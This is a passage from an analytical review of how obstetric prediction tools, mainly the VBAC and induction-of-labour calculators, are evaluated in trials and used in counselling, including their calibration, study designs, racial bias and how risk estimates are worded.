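Dunn and Levine's calculator estimates the risk of complications from labour but not from planned caesarean, which they excluded from their data. A woman who learns that labour carries a 10% risk of complications for her still doesn't know whether surgery carries 4% or 11%. Grobman, Lai and colleagues compared women who chose labour with women who chose surgery within the same network, so data on both options exist, but confounding makes it hard to estimate the risk of surgery from them. The odd result for planned surgery in the 835-woman study shows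 how misleading such an estimate could be if it were based simply on what happened to women who had the operation.

Predicting the outcomes of both options would not entirely prevent self-fulfilling predictions either, because "if you attempt labour" does not specify how the labour will be managed. One team may wait two hours longer than another before intervening. The prediction would have to specify the management, and staff would have to follow it whatever the score.

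The other remedy is a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns some clinicians or hospitals to use the tool and others to work without it, then compares the outcomes of all their patients. Randomising clinicians or hospitals is better than randomising individual women in one respect, because a doctor who sees scores for half of her patients may start to treat the rest differently too. Such a trial can detect harm that a calibration check would miss. In the example of the imaginary labour ward, hospitals with the calculator would have had 350 unplanned caesareans per 1,000 labours, compared with 275 in hospitals without it.

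Women's values differ, which makes it hard to choose what such a trial should measure. ACOG observed in 2017 that no VBAC prediction model had been shown to improve patients' outcomes, but a higher VBAC rate would be a poor measure of improvement. If a woman who would attempt a vaginal birth only with at least a 60% chance of success learns that her chance is 55% and books a planned caesarean, she has made the better choice for herself, even though the VBAC rate may fall. Researchers need to count complications in all women, including those who choose surgery, and to ask each woman before the birth what matters to her and whether her plan reflects it.

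## Prospective studies of clinical benefit

A calculator can be accurate without doing any good. To test whether it helps, researchers have to introduce it and compare births where it is used with births under ordinary care. Obstetric researchers have done this only a few times, usually with the calculator as one part of a larger programme, so it is hard to attribute any change to the predicted probability itself.

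### Study designs and the errors they leave

| Design | What researchers compare | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Silent evaluation | Hidden predictions with the births that follow | It tests accuracy only, because nobody acts on the scores |
| Before-and-after study | One hospital before and after it adopts the tool | Anything else that changed at about the same time |
| Matched hospitals, not randomised | Hospitals that use the tool with similar ones that don't | The hospitals may have differed already |
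| Individually randomised trial | Women with and without the tool at the same hospital | Clinicians may apply what they learn from the tool to everybody |
| Cluster randomised trial | Whole hospitals with and without the tool | With few hospitals, the groups may differ by chance |
| Stepped-wedge trial | Hospitals that start using the tool on randomly assigned dates | The analysis has to separate the tool's effect from the trend over time |

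Before-and-after studies are also vulnerable to regression to the mean. A hospital may adopt a tool because it has had a bad year, and the next year will tend to be better whether or not the tool works.

Comparing whole hospitals also has a statistical cost. Women at one hospital share its doctors and habits, so their outcomes resemble one another and each extra woman adds less information. A study of n women, with m at each hospital, is worth about

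n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent women. Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. With 77 women at each of 12 hospitals and a ρ of 0.02, 924 women count as about 367.

### Two European studies of decision aids

The British DiAMOND trial, reported in *Two decision aids for mode of delivery* (2007), randomly assigned women with a previous caesarean to usual care, an information programme or decision analysis. Decision analysis combines the probability of each outcome with the value a woman gives it to work out which mode of delivery would suit her best. In the decision analysis group, 37% of women gave birth vaginally, compared with 30% in the usual care group, but this difference could be due to chance (adjusted odds ratio 1.42, 95% CI 0.94 to 2.14). The information programme produced no such difference.

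Both programmes reduced decisional conflict, a questionnaire score out of 100 for how unsure and uninformed a person feels about a choice. Information alone lowered it by 6.2 points and decision analysis by 4.0. Vankan, Schoorel and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of the use of a decision aid*, treated about 5 points as the smallest difference worth detecting when they planned a later Dutch study. By that standard, the simpler, information-only programme did at least as well as decision analysis. A lower score is weak evidence of a better choice, because a wrong percentage presented with confidence might reassure a woman as much as a correct one.

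Vankan and colleagues describe their study, SIMPLE II, as the first prospective comparison of a decision aid that included a prediction model for vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC). Clinicians at six hospitals gave women the aid before 36 weeks. At a consultation around 36 weeks, they entered each woman's details into the model and showed her the resulting percentage, without a cut-off. Six other hospitals of similar type and VBAC rate continued their usual counselling.

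| | Hospitals with the aid (483 women) | Usual counselling (441 women) |
|---|---|---|
| VBAC | 44.9% | 46.0% |
| Planned repeat caesarean | 41.6% | 31.1% |
| Unplanned caesarean | 13.5% | 22.9% |

If the aid caused these differences, it benefited most women. If an unplanned caesarean is valued at 0, a VBAC at 1 and a planned caesarean at u, the Dutch difference is an average gain of 0.105u − 0.011 per woman, which is positive for any u above about 0.10. Only a woman willing to attempt labour with a chance of success below about 10% would do better with the usual counselling. The total number of caesareans hardly differed, so the aid would not have left many more women with a second scar in their next pregnancy.

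It is doubtful that the aid caused them, though. Only 269 of the 483 women (56%) received it, and Vankan and colleagues' figures allow a comparison with the 214 who did not:

| | Received the aid | Same hospitals, no aid | Usual counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned repeat caesarean | 41.6% | 41.6% | 31.1% |
| Trials of labour ending in VBAC | 83% | 70% | 67% |

Women who never saw the aid chose surgery at the same rate as women who did. Vankan and colleagues suggest that clinicians at these hospitals had learned from the aid and counselled everyone differently. But the hospitals were all in one region, which the researchers chose, and may already have been performing more planned caesareans before the study. Earlier rates of planned caesarean would help to settle this, but the article compares only the earlier VBAC rates, which were 46% and 53%, a bigger gap than at the end of the study.

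Vankan and colleagues attribute the higher success rate among women who received the aid to better selection, meaning that women with good chances chose labour and women with poor chances chose surgery. If choices based on the predicted percentage explained the difference, adjusting for the factors used to calculate that percentage should have removed it. The adjustment only lowered the odds ratio for success from 2.4 to 2.0 (95% CI 1.17 to 3.28). Most of the difference must therefore come from something else, such as how staff managed the labours, or unrecorded differences between women whose clinicians remembered the aid and women whose clinicians forgot.

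The study also did not achieve its main purpose, which was to establish that the aid leaves the VBAC rate intact. The researchers had decided beforehand that a relative fall of more than 10%, equivalent to an odds ratio below 0.83, would be unacceptable. They estimated an odds ratio of 0.92, but the interval ran from 0.69 to 1.23. At the lower end, the VBAC rate would have fallen from 46% to 37%.

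Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the published methods describe no correction for the grouping of women within hospitals. With a ρ of 0.02, the interval for unplanned caesareans (odds ratio 0.57) would widen from 0.40–0.82 to about 0.32–1.01. Vankan and colleagues assumed a ρ of 0.2 when they planned the study, and at that value their 924 women would give only as much information as 57 independent women. The true ρ is unknown, but Dutch VBAC rates varied considerably between hospitals.

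Women at the intervention hospitals felt more involved in the decision (133 of 137 who answered, against 78 of 119), but fewer than three in ten of the women studied answered. Major complications affected 6.7% of mothers or babies with the aid and 6.4% without it. The relative risk was 1.05 (interval 0.64 to 1.74), so the aid could have had a sizeable benefit or harm.

### PROCEED: a randomised test of the VBAC calculator

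The American PROCEED trial gives the cleanest evidence on a VBAC calculator in counselling, because women were randomly assigned to use it. Kuppermann, Kaimal and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a Patient-Centered Decision Support Tool*, recruited 1,485 women in Boston, Chicago and the San Francisco Bay Area who had had one caesarean. Half used a tool on a tablet before 25 weeks of pregnancy. The trial's registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah, lists the tool's four parts: a calculator for the chance of VBAC, pages with diagrams of the possible outcomes, exercises to help the woman work out what mattered to her, and a printed summary to keep.

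| | With the tool | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of labour | 43.3% | 46.2% |
| VBAC | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Unplanned caesarean (by subtraction) | 11.5% | 14.4% |

Chance could explain the difference in trials of labour. The groups also scored alike on five measures of decision quality. *Impact of health literacy and primary language*, a later analysis of the same trial, states that staff who did not know each woman's group collected the women's own reports by telephone late in pregnancy. The similar scores are stronger evidence against the tool than the labour result, because the tool could benefit women without changing how many attempt labour, but it should at least have left them knowing more or feeling surer of their choice.

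A trial could miss a tool's benefit if the overall rate of attempted labour stays the same. Suppose half of all women would have an 80% chance of VBAC if they attempted labour, the other half would have a 50% chance, and 45% of each group attempt it. With a tool, 60% of the first group and 30% of the second attempt labour, so the overall rate is still 45%. VBACs rise from 29.3% to 31.5% of all women, and unplanned caesareans fall from 15.8% to 13.5%. To detect that fall reliably, a trial would need nearly 3,900 women in each arm, about five times as many as PROCEED had.

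The trial is therefore compatible with a small improvement of this kind. Unplanned caesareans were 2.9 percentage points less common with the tool, with an interval from about six points fewer to half a point more. Researchers could test for better sorting directly by checking whether women who had seen their predicted chance made choices that followed it more closely than women who had not. They would need to calculate scores for the control group too and keep them hidden.

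Several features of PROCEED may have weakened the tool's effect. Women used the tool months before the birth, and each decided whether to show the summary to her clinician, whereas in the Dutch study the clinician and the woman looked at the percentage together when they made the plan. The comparison group also received counselling from their clinicians about labour and surgery. Clinicians counselled women from both groups, so some of what they learned from the printed summaries may have reached women without the tool. Almost half of the comparison group attempted labour, far above the national share. In *Effect of Support Tool on Rates of Trial of Labor*, an interview about the results, the researchers said that nobody knows whether the tool would do more for women with different initial preferences.

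### PRISMA: fewer complications, but from a package

The largest trial did find a health benefit. Chaillet, Mâsse and colleagues (2024), in *Perinatal morbidity among women with a previous caesarean delivery (PRISMA trial)*, recorded births at 40 hospitals in Quebec for a year, then randomly assigned 20 of the hospitals to a new programme and followed all 40 for two more years. The data cover 21,281 women with one earlier caesarean. The programme had several parts:

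- a decision aid, preferably early in pregnancy
- an estimate of the chance of vaginal birth, for which the trial's protocol, *A cluster-randomized trial to reduce major perinatal morbidity*, names the model behind the 2007 VBAC calculator
- an ultrasound measurement of the lower part of the uterus late in pregnancy, to estimate the risk of rupture
- a day of training in the care of these women in labour, with a half-day repeat
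- step-by-step guides and a modified chart for following the progress of labour

Chaillet and colleagues compared how much the rate of major complications changed in each group:

| Major complications | Programme, before | Programme, after | Control, before | Control, after | Adjusted odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 3.98% | 3.80% | 3.14% | 4.26% | 0.72 (0.52–0.99) |
| Mother | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.54 (0.33–0.89) |

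For babies, the crude effect is (3.80 − 3.98) − (4.26 − 3.14) = −1.30 percentage points, nearly all of it from the rise at the control hospitals. A 2017 change in provincial policy partly explains that rise. More hospitals began to offer breathing support that counted as a major complication, but this happened equally in both groups. With breathing problems excluded, complications fell from 2.1% to 1.4% with the programme and rose from 1.7% to 2.1% without it (odds ratio 0.59, 0.41 to 0.86). The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, but it makes the result more convincing.

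Subtracting the earlier rates can exaggerate an effect. The control hospitals began with fewer complications, and if that was partly luck, their rate would have risen anyway. Comparing the hospitals only over the two years after the programme began gives a crude odds ratio of 0.89 for babies (interval about 0.75 to 1.05, before any allowance for grouping) and 0.72 for mothers (0.57 to 0.91). These figures would understate the effect if the programme hospitals had riskier patients from the start, so the true effect probably lies between the two sets of estimates.

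The benefit is unlikely to have come from the calculator, and the results are what better care during labour would produce. The share of women attempting labour rose by about one percentage point in both groups, and the VBAC rate did not change significantly either. Only women who attempted labour saw an improvement. The odds of major complications fell by about half for these women (odds ratio 0.43) and for their babies (0.52). Much of the improvement came from fewer babies with dangerously acidic blood, a sign of oxygen shortage in labour, and from a smaller rise in injuries to the mother's internal organs.

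The totals could also have stayed the same while some women were better matched to labour or surgery, as in the PROCEED example. Chaillet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which parts of the programme worked. Researchers could measure the prediction's effect by giving every hospital the training and randomising only the prediction. Until someone runs such a trial, PRISMA supports adopting the whole programme, and a clinic that adds only the calculator to its website should not expect the same results.

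### The induction calculator in Philadelphia

Hamm and colleagues reported larger changes at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, where the induction calculator was developed. They compared 788 inductions in the year before July 2018 with 822 in the year after. In the second year, a clinician calculated each woman's risk when she arrived and put it on a sticker on the labour ward's central board, where every doctor and nurse could see it. The clinician also used a prepared script to tell her which of four risk bands she was in. Staff were not required to manage labour differently, but the researchers expected that knowing the score would influence them.

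Overall, caesareans fell from 28.9% to 20.3% of inductions. Complications for the mother within 30 days, such as heavy bleeding and infection, fell from 17.9% to 11.6%.

| Predicted risk of caesarean | Caesareans before | Caesareans after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 12.8% | 6.4% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| 20–39.9% | 24.5% | 18.9% | 16.1% | 11.4% |
| 40–59.9% | 51.7% | 33.0% | 25.9% | 18.1% |
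| 60% or more | 61.1% | 52.6% | 27.8% | 14.0% |

The first year was in effect a silent evaluation, because the researchers calculated those scores afterwards. The caesarean rate in every risk band was within the predicted range, as expected at the hospital that built the tool. In the second year, women with a predicted risk of at least 40% and below 60% had a caesarean rate of 33.0%. The predictions were now too high for this group, perhaps because using the calculator had changed the women's care, which would be the opposite of a self-fulfilling prediction.

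If each band had kept its old caesarean rate, the second year would have had about 240 caesareans instead of 167. Nearly half of this difference of 73 came from the 40–59.9% band. Caesareans for failed induction fell from 75 to 42, and from eight to none in the lowest band. That diagnosis depends heavily on how long staff are willing to wait. Babies did no worse, with serious problems in 10.3% before and 9.0% after. These results fit the idea that the scores made staff willing to wait longer.

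Other things changed in the same period, however. The ARRIVE trial, which found fewer caesareans among low-risk first-time mothers induced at 39 weeks, came out the month after the calculator's launch. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Induction of labor reduces cesarean delivery rates* reports that elective inductions became more common across the country. In Philadelphia the share of elective and similar inductions rose from 16.4% to 22.1%. This change in the mix of women cannot explain much by itself. Even if the extra 5.7% had no caesareans instead of the average 28.9%, the overall rate would have fallen by only 1.6 points. But the trial may also have changed how long doctors everywhere were prepared to wait during an induction, and adjusting for the women's characteristics cannot remove that effect.

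The fall in infections suggests that something besides the calculator helped. Wound infections or separations fell from 37 to 11. If all of them followed caesareans, the rate per operation fell from 16.2% to 6.6%. At the old rate, the smaller number of caesareans would still have led to about 27 cases. The avoided caesareans may have been the ones most prone to infection because they would have followed the longest labours. A change in surgical care would explain the drop at least as well, although Hamm and colleagues state that the hospital introduced no other measures to reduce complications. Complications also fell in all four bands, including the highest, where the caesarean rate did not fall significantly.

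Staff attention is another possible cause, since doctors who know that colleagues are studying their inductions may take more care over them, whatever the sticker shows. *Daily weekday audit and feedback to clinicians for an inpatient intervention* describes how the hospital checked each weekday whether clinicians had used the calculator and told them the result. Comparison with a single earlier year also cannot show whether caesareans were already falling or whether that year was unusually bad.

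The study offers little evidence about counselling, because the women had already agreed to induction. Their median satisfaction with the birth rose from 39 to 40 on a scale from 10 to 50, but the difference was no longer clearly significant after adjustment.

### A second test and a randomised roll-out

Hamm, Steele and colleagues (2025) compared about 2,000 inductions in the six months before and after two units added the calculator to their electronic health records. Use of the calculator increased substantially, but outcomes did not improve. The adjusted relative risk was 1.18 for maternal complications (95% CI 0.91 to 1.53) and 1.19 for caesarean (0.99 to 1.43).

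The first unit had promoted the web version since 2018, so the version in the record could add little there. The second had not, so it is the closer equivalent of the 2020 study. Caesareans rose there by 30% (1.02 to 1.66), specifically among women with a predicted risk of 60% or more. Staff may have seen a high score and turned to caesarean sooner. Hamm, Steele and colleagues warn against using the calculator to justify a caesarean without a clinical reason. They also point out that the earlier rate was lower than expected and the later one was typical, so the rise may reflect regression to the mean.

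That explanation is reasonable, but one unusually bad year can make a calculator look beneficial just as six unusually good months can make it look harmful. The women in the later period also had more high blood pressure and more inductions because of concern about the baby. The two studies do not establish whether the induction calculator lowers caesarean rates, raises them or has no effect.

A stepped-wedge trial should give a better answer. Syfrah (2024) reproduces the registration (NCT06488092), which plans for 20,000 women at 14 American hospitals. DecenTrialz's *IC-CS Risk* adds that the hospitals belong to four institutions and adopt the calculator in a randomised order. At most points in the trial, some hospitals will be using it while others wait. A typical analysis fits

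logit(P) = hospital + period + θ × (calculator in use),

where P is the chance of a caesarean and the last term is 1 once a hospital has started. The period term absorbs any trend that all the hospitals share, such as a gradual change in how doctors manage inductions, and θ estimates the calculator's effect. The model can still mislead if trends differ between hospitals, or if doctors at the waiting hospitals open the public web version.

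The two main outcomes are caesareans for any reason and complications for the mother. Complications for the baby are a secondary outcome. The registration, last updated in September 2025, contains no results, and the researchers expect to finish in September 2027. FindATrial's *Calculating cesarean section risk during labor induction* describes related federally funded research that will also use qualitative methods to study how the score influences clinical decisions. The 2020 study did not examine that influence, which matters for interpreting any result because the same drop in caesareans could come from patience or from better care in general.

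### When a prediction leads to a set action

A prediction is easier to evaluate when it is clear what care should follow from it, as in a recent British trial. *Scheduled birth at term for the prevention of pre-eclampsia (PREVENT-PE)*, by James Goadsby and colleagues (2025), tested a model that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia at about 36 weeks. Clinicians offered a planned early-term birth to women with an estimated risk of at least 1 in 50, according to ReachMD's *Scheduled Birth at Term Reduced Pre-Eclampsia in PREVENT-PE* (2026).

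HealthDay's *Planned early-term birth cuts preeclampsia incidence in high-risk women* (2025) reports that, among 8,094 women, pre-eclampsia occurred in 3.9% of births with screening and 5.6% with usual care, or about one case fewer for every 59 women assigned to screening. King's College London's *Planned birth at term reduces pre-eclampsia in those at high risk* reports no increase in emergency caesareans or in babies needing neonatal care.

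The trial could use a health outcome because almost all women want to avoid pre-eclampsia, and because every woman with the same score received the same offer. It tested the whole strategy, so its result does not show that this model does better than a simpler one, or than offering early birth to everyone. Part of the benefit also follows almost automatically from earlier birth, since a woman who gives birth at 38 weeks cannot develop pre-eclampsia at 40 weeks while still pregnant. A follow-on trial at several hospitals, ISRCTN's *Pre-eclampsia prevention by timed birth at term 2 (PREVENT-2)*, will examine a similar strategy.

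A VBAC calculator's score does not lead to a single action such as early birth, because the right choice depends on the chance of success each woman would require before attempting a vaginal birth. Attaching a fixed action to the score would simplify the trial but make the counselling worse.

The ORACLE-AI trial tests a tool for use during labour. A good result would support using predictions to manage labour, but not to counsel women beforehand.

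### Outcomes for judging a counselling tool

The most direct measure of benefit is whether women's birth plans suit their own priorities. Before randomisation, researchers could ask each woman for her decision threshold, the lowest chance of vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) at which she would plan to attempt one. If she then chose against her threshold, her loss would be the difference between the threshold and her chance of VBAC. The trial would compare the average loss with and without the tool.

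This measure needs an independent estimate of each woman's chance. If researchers took the estimate straight from the calculator, the tool would score well for persuading women to believe it, even where its percentages were wrong. They would first have to recalibrate the scores on the trial's own births in both groups. Thresholds are also imperfect, since some women will find the question artificial and others will change their minds. Women's knowledge of their options, their decisional conflict and their regret some months after the birth can support the measure but shouldn't replace it.

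Studies must still report health outcomes for all the women counselled. Success rates among women who attempt labour are not an adequate substitute, because a clinic can raise them by discouraging women with a middling chance from trying. For the same reason, studies should report planned and unplanned caesareans together. They should also report each serious complication separately as well as in a combined total. In PRISMA, injuries to internal organs made up 104 of the 125 cases of major maternal complications in the programme group after the programme began, so the combined figure mostly reflects those injuries.

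A counselling tool is more fairly judged by whether it improves the fit between women's plans and their priorities, in a trial large enough to rule out a meaningful increase in harm. Expecting a percentage alone to reduce serious complications would be unrealistic. PRISMA's planners wanted 40 hospitals to detect a 25% reduction from an entire programme, and a calculator changes the plans of only some women. Researchers should also report results by score band and by ethnicity, to check that low-scoring women are not losing the option of labour. PRISMA could not report results by ethnicity because the hospitals' records did not include race or ethnicity.

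The induction calculator needs a different standard if clinicians use it only after a woman is admitted. By then she has chosen induction and hopes for a vaginal birth, so fewer caesareans would normally be a benefit if she and the baby are no worse off. To test whether the calculator helps women decide whether to be induced, researchers would have to give them the estimate before they decide and include in the study those who then choose to wait.

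## How patients and clinicians use the number in counselling

An accurate model can still mislead a woman if her clinician enters the wrong facts, words the result badly or treats it as a rule. Comparing predictions with past births does not detect these faults. Validation therefore also has to check what the clinician enters and says, what the woman understands, and whether both options stay open to her.

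### Consultations at four American sites

In *Automating Racism*, the obstetrician Nicholas Rubashkin and five co-researchers studied how clinicians and patients used the VBAC calculator at three academic hospitals, two in northern California and one in the Northeast, and at a community practice in the Southwest. Between April 2019 and October 2020 they interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients and recorded 14 prenatal visits. The calculator still used race and ethnicity at the time, and the researchers identified four habits through which the lower scores of Black and Hispanic women affected their care.

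Some clinicians followed strict cut-offs. One described a policy of caesarean for anyone with a score below 63%. At a site with a cut-off, a quality project changed the electronic record so that clinicians had to place each patient in a quartile of scores before finishing their notes. The project aimed to identify who was supporting low-scoring women in labour. Destiny (a pseudonym, like the other names), a Black woman with a score of 12%, had a VBAC after her obstetrician made an exception for her. A strictly applied cut-off would have denied her the attempt. Her birth doesn't prove the score wrong, since about one in eight women with a correct score of 12% would have a VBAC.

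The calculator also became routine even where nobody required it. Trainees looked up every patient's score before clinic because their supervisors expected it. Some clinicians used the number to start a wider discussion, and others stopped using it after noticing that it made no difference to women who had already decided.

Clinicians sometimes concealed how they had reached their advice. Chloe, a Black woman with a score of 25%, had to argue for the option of a VBAC. When she asked about it, her obstetrician answered that they would schedule a caesarean, and listed her weight, age and race as reasons only when she pressed. Justine, a White woman with a score of 77%, was told that her factors were in her favour, but not that race was one of them. Her high score left both options open to her, and she chose a planned caesarean.

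The calculator also required staff to assign each woman to a single racial category, which they often did by reflex. Beatriz, a patient of Hispanic and White parentage, had a clinician who suggested recording her as White. Her score was 40% or 56% depending on the category chosen, and her site applied a cut-off.

Interviews and recordings are good evidence that such things happen, and they capture details that a questionnaire would miss, such as Chloe having to press her doctor for the reasons behind the advice. But they cannot show how common the habits are. The evidence on cut-offs is especially limited because 28 patients and 13 clinicians were in northern California, where neither hospital used one. At most three patients and four clinicians were at sites that did. The researchers also showed some women their scores in follow-up interviews because no clinician had done so, and those women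 were reacting to the study rather than to their care.

The design used by Rubashkin's team does not support their claim that the calculator led to fewer attempts at VBAC among women from racial minorities. They had no comparison group without the calculator, and 23 of their 31 patients went into labour.

### How common these habits are

The team cite a national survey of certified nurse-midwives in which 40% reported that the physicians they worked with required use of the calculator, and another 21% reported cut-offs that prohibited or discouraged VBAC.

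For *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* (2024), Cron, Shapiro and colleagues sent 11 questions to 356 clinicians at NewYork-Presbyterian's eight maternity sites, and 125 (35%) replied. Of the respondents, 65% used a validated calculator, 23% did not know about the 2021 revision, and 10% believed that race or ethnicity contributes to the success of a VBAC. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, so awareness may have been lower among those who did not. A clinician who had not heard of the revision might still have been using the new version, because the official web page had changed, but would not have noticed an old equation in a phone app or a record template.

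The clinicians who used no calculator relied on much the same facts. Asked to rank 11 factors, 57% of them put earlier vaginal birth, earlier VBAC and the reasons for previous caesareans in their top three. If the calculator were banned, clinicians would therefore still make predictions, but in their heads, where nobody could check the calibration.

Women who are set on a VBAC may care little about the number, but some object to how it was calculated. UCSF Bixby Center's *A patient-led approach to vaginal birth after c-section* describes Marta, a Hispanic woman with a score of 25%, who was angry that the calculation included her race. Rubashkin and colleagues list "modifying the probability for VBAC" among patients' approaches. This makes sense if a woman changes something that affects her labour, such as moving to a hospital that operates less readily, but not if she assumes she can improve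 her chances by changing any of the calculator's inputs.

### Health literacy and language

In *Impact of health literacy and primary language on the decision to pursue*, Leon-Martinez, Dehlendorf and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from 1,455 women in PROCEED, the trial in which a decision tool made no clear difference to how many attempted labour. They tested health literacy with six questions about a nutrition label and classed the 396 women who scored four or less as having limited health literacy.

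Late in pregnancy, women with limited health literacy averaged 3.9 out of 8 on a test of knowledge about labour and planned caesarean, compared with 5.4 for the others. Yet the two groups felt about equally sure of their decisions, with almost identical scores for decisional conflict (17.7 and 17.2 out of 100). A developer who only asks users whether they feel informed will therefore miss the difference in knowledge. The average of 5.4 was also unimpressive for a group in which half the women had a professional or graduate degree.

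After adjustment, women with limited health literacy had lower odds of attempting labour (odds ratio 0.60, 95% CI 0.38 to 0.93). The unadjusted rates were nearly equal, at 44% and 45%, but at enrolment 54% of the women with limited health literacy had leaned towards a vaginal birth, compared with 45% of the others. More of them seem to have moved away from their initial preference, and it is unclear from the data whether this was due to medical advice, misunderstanding or a genuine change of mind.

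The 255 women whose first language was not English had nearly the opposite pattern. Their knowledge was similar after adjustment, but decisional conflict was 3.9 points higher (1.4 to 6.3). This difference is small, below the five points Vankan and colleagues had considered worth detecting. Only 103 women in the trial chose a Spanish interview, so more than half of this group probably answered in English.

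### Wording the estimate

A natural frequency expresses a probability as a count of people, such as "about 60 of 100 women like you who attempt labour". Psychologists have generally found that people handle natural frequencies better than percentages when they must combine several probabilities, for example to work out what a positive screening test means. A patient told her chance of VBAC has only one probability to understand, so natural frequencies may help her less. They still have the advantage that the clinician must say which group of women the number describes.

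The clinician should also state both outcomes, because "60% succeed" and "40% fail" contain the same information but could easily leave different impressions. The standard terms also imply a judgement. Barnea and colleagues dropped "trial of labor" from the FIGO recommendations after women objected to it, although they kept "successful" and "unsuccessful".

FIGO wants counselling to cover four things: the chance of VBAC, the woman's own risk of uterine rupture, her plans for more children and her preferences. She needs the absolute risks of each option. ACOG's practice bulletin, reproduced by the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Midwife Advisory Committee* (2025), gives the rate of uterine rupture as 0.71% with a trial of labour and 0.02% with a planned repeat caesarean. A clinician could truthfully describe the risk with labour as 35 times as high, or as 69 extra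 ruptures in 10,000 births. The first description sounds far more alarming, and a woman cannot judge it without knowing how small the risk is with a planned repeat caesarean.

Some comparisons are too uncertain to present as a difference. Blood transfusions are slightly more common with labour in ACOG's table (0.66% against 0.46%) but less common in the FIGO figures (0.9% against 1.2%), even though both come from the same 2010 American evidence review. ACOG's table covers only births at term, which may explain the reversal. Clinicians can fairly tell a patient that roughly 1 woman in 100 needs a transfusion either way.

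Suppose the calculator gives a woman a 60% chance of VBAC. Her clinician could word it badly:

> "You've only got a 60% chance of success, and if it fails you're much more likely to have complications. I'd book the caesarean."

"Only" and "fails" push her towards surgery, "much more likely" has no number attached, and she hears nothing about the risks of the operation. The recommendation also comes before any question about what she wants. A better version takes longer:

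> "Think of 100 women with the same answers as you who plan a vaginal birth. We'd expect about 60 to have one and about 40 to have a caesarean during labour. I can't tell you which group you'd be in. In 10,000 labours after a caesarean, the scar tears in about 71, and about 13 babies die around the time of birth. In 10,000 planned caesareans, the scar tears in about 2, and about 5 babies die around the time of birth. A caesarean during labour has more complications than a planned one, and every caesarean adds some risk to later pregnancies. These figures come from other hospitals, so ours may differ. You can choose to plan either a vaginal birth or a caesarean. What matters most to you about this birth?"

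The complication figures for labour are averages over all women who attempt it. A woman with a 60% chance of vaginal birth is more likely than most of them to need an unplanned caesarean, so her risk of complications is probably higher than the average. A hospital that records complications by score band could give her a more accurate figure.

### The confidence interval and the single birth

If the screen shows 60% with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 65%, the interval describes how precisely the data locate the average for women like her. It does not describe her own birth, which will be vaginal or caesarean. For a simple proportion based on n similar women, the interval extends

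1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

in each direction. That is about 10 percentage points with 100 women and one point with 10,000. With 10,000 the clinician would know the average almost exactly, and 40 of every 100 women would still have a caesarean. A narrow interval therefore doesn't mean that anyone can predict how her labour will end.

The interval also doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong for this hospital. In Addis Ababa, women with predictions between 70% and 90% had a VBAC rate about 20 percentage points lower than predicted. On its calculator page, the MFMU Network tells users to treat the values as estimates and warns of small differences due to rounding, but using the calculator in a new hospital can cause errors many times larger.

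The width of the interval often makes no difference to the choice. If a woman's chance is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, her best choice is the same as if it were 60%, the average of the two. The width matters when the chance at which she would change her mind lies inside the interval and she can wait for better information, such as whether labour starts by itself.

### How doctors respond to AI advice

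Clinicians also have to interpret predictions, and a Danish trial is testing whether the format affects how well they do it. The trial is planned to include 125 doctors from seven hospitals (NCT07402668, reproduced in Syfrah 2026). Each doctor reads case descriptions with ultrasound images of the cervix, judges the risk of preterm birth, and rates their confidence from 0 to 10. An AI system then gives advice, and the doctor answers again. Half the doctors see a verdict ("preterm" or "term") and half see a percentage. They do not know that the researchers are comparing two formats.

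The main outcome is the Brier score, which measures how closely doctors' confidence matches whether they are right. A doctor who is 80% confident scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. The researchers will also count how often doctors switch from a wrong answer to a right one, and from a right answer to a wrong one. The registration contained no results when it was last updated in June 2026.

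The confidence scale could make the main result harder to interpret. On a question with two answers, a doctor who is guessing should choose 5, for an average score of 0.25. A doctor with the same knowledge who chooses 0 to mean "no idea" would average a worse score of 0.5. Even a clear result would apply only to doctors working alone on written cases, so it would not show how the format affects a conversation with a patient. But the question matters for delivery tools, because "caesarean likely" could mean a risk of 51% or 95%.

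### A bleeding-risk app for informed consent

A tool can be used in consent discussions before anyone has tested the risk levels it gives patients. *Evaluating Postpartum Hemorrhage Transfusion Risk With a Machine Learning Model* (Glance, Nielson and Bonnema, 2026) describes a prototype app built at an Ohio health system after doctors asked for help discussing the risk of a transfusion for heavy bleeding after birth. A clinician enters the mode of delivery, whether labour was induced and the reason for any caesarean, and the app classes the woman's risk as low, moderate or high. The AUC was 0.705. The researchers report no calibration and advise external validation before clinical use.

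The sample is a bigger problem than the AUC. Between 2% and 2.7% of women at these hospitals had a transfusion, but the published sensitivity (96%), specificity (25%) and positive predictive value (69%) can all be correct only if about 64% of the test records included one. The researchers used a convenience sample of 1,734 births from 62,521, which must have had a far higher proportion of transfusions than the hospitals' births overall.

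If the sensitivity and specificity held in ordinary practice, the results for 1,000 women with a transfusion rate of 2.5% would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Has a transfusion (25) | 24 | 1 |
| Has no transfusion (975) | 731 | 244 |

The app would flag about three-quarters of all women as high risk, and only 3% of those flagged would have a transfusion. A woman who changed her birth plan because of the flag would probably have done so unnecessarily.

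The model's main input is also unsuitable for planning. The model compares actual vaginal births with actual caesareans, but a woman who chooses to attempt a vaginal birth has no guarantee of having one. ACOG's bulletin warns against this comparison for VBAC for the same reason.

### Refusing labour because of a low score

ACOG's current bulletin, published in 2019 and reaffirmed in 2024, does not support a cut-off. It advises clinicians to counsel most women with one earlier low horizontal caesarean about a trial of labour and to offer them one. The main exceptions are women at high risk of uterine rupture, such as those with a vertical cut in the upper uterus or an earlier rupture, and women who cannot safely give birth vaginally for another reason, such as placenta praevia. A low score is not one of these exceptions, and the bulletin keeps the 2017 edition's statement that a chance of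 vaginal birth below 70% does not rule out a trial of labour. In 2021 ACOG added an advisory that, according to Cron and colleagues, sets out the calculator's limitations and directs clinicians to the version without race.

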